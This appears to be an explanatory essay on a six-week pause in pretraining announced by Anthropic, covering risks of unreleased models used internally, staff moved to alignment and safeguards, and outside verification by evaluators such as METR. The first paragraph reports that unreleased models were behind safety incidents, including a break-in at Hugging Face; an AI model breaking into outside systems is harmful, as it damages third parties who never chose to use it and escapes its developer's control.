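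Internal use protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but the model itself can still harm outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." According to Mills, unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face was harmed even though it hadn't chosen to use the model.

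A withheld model can also help its developer build a stronger one. A developer that allows this is like a water company that refuses to connect new houses but connects its own factory. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to limit this kind of growth, but Anthropic can use the model in its research once the wait ends.

### What to build in six weeks

A pause helps only if someone adds capacity while it lasts. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged companies to "make wise use of the time we gain". Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about eleven and a half person-years of work, though newcomers to a project usually need time to become useful.

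Six weeks is enough for some repairs, such as Anthropic's rebuilding of its environment checks in the spring, but a new generation of misuse filters may take much longer. Amodei has said that the pretraining delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That condition is more useful than a fixed end date, but the company would be judging its own work while competitors are a few months behind or ahead.

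Some outsiders doubt that the pause is real. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The public can't check this, but Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models much like an employee's. If that access extends to training plans and security work, the evaluators could check in January what the company has built before pretraining starts.
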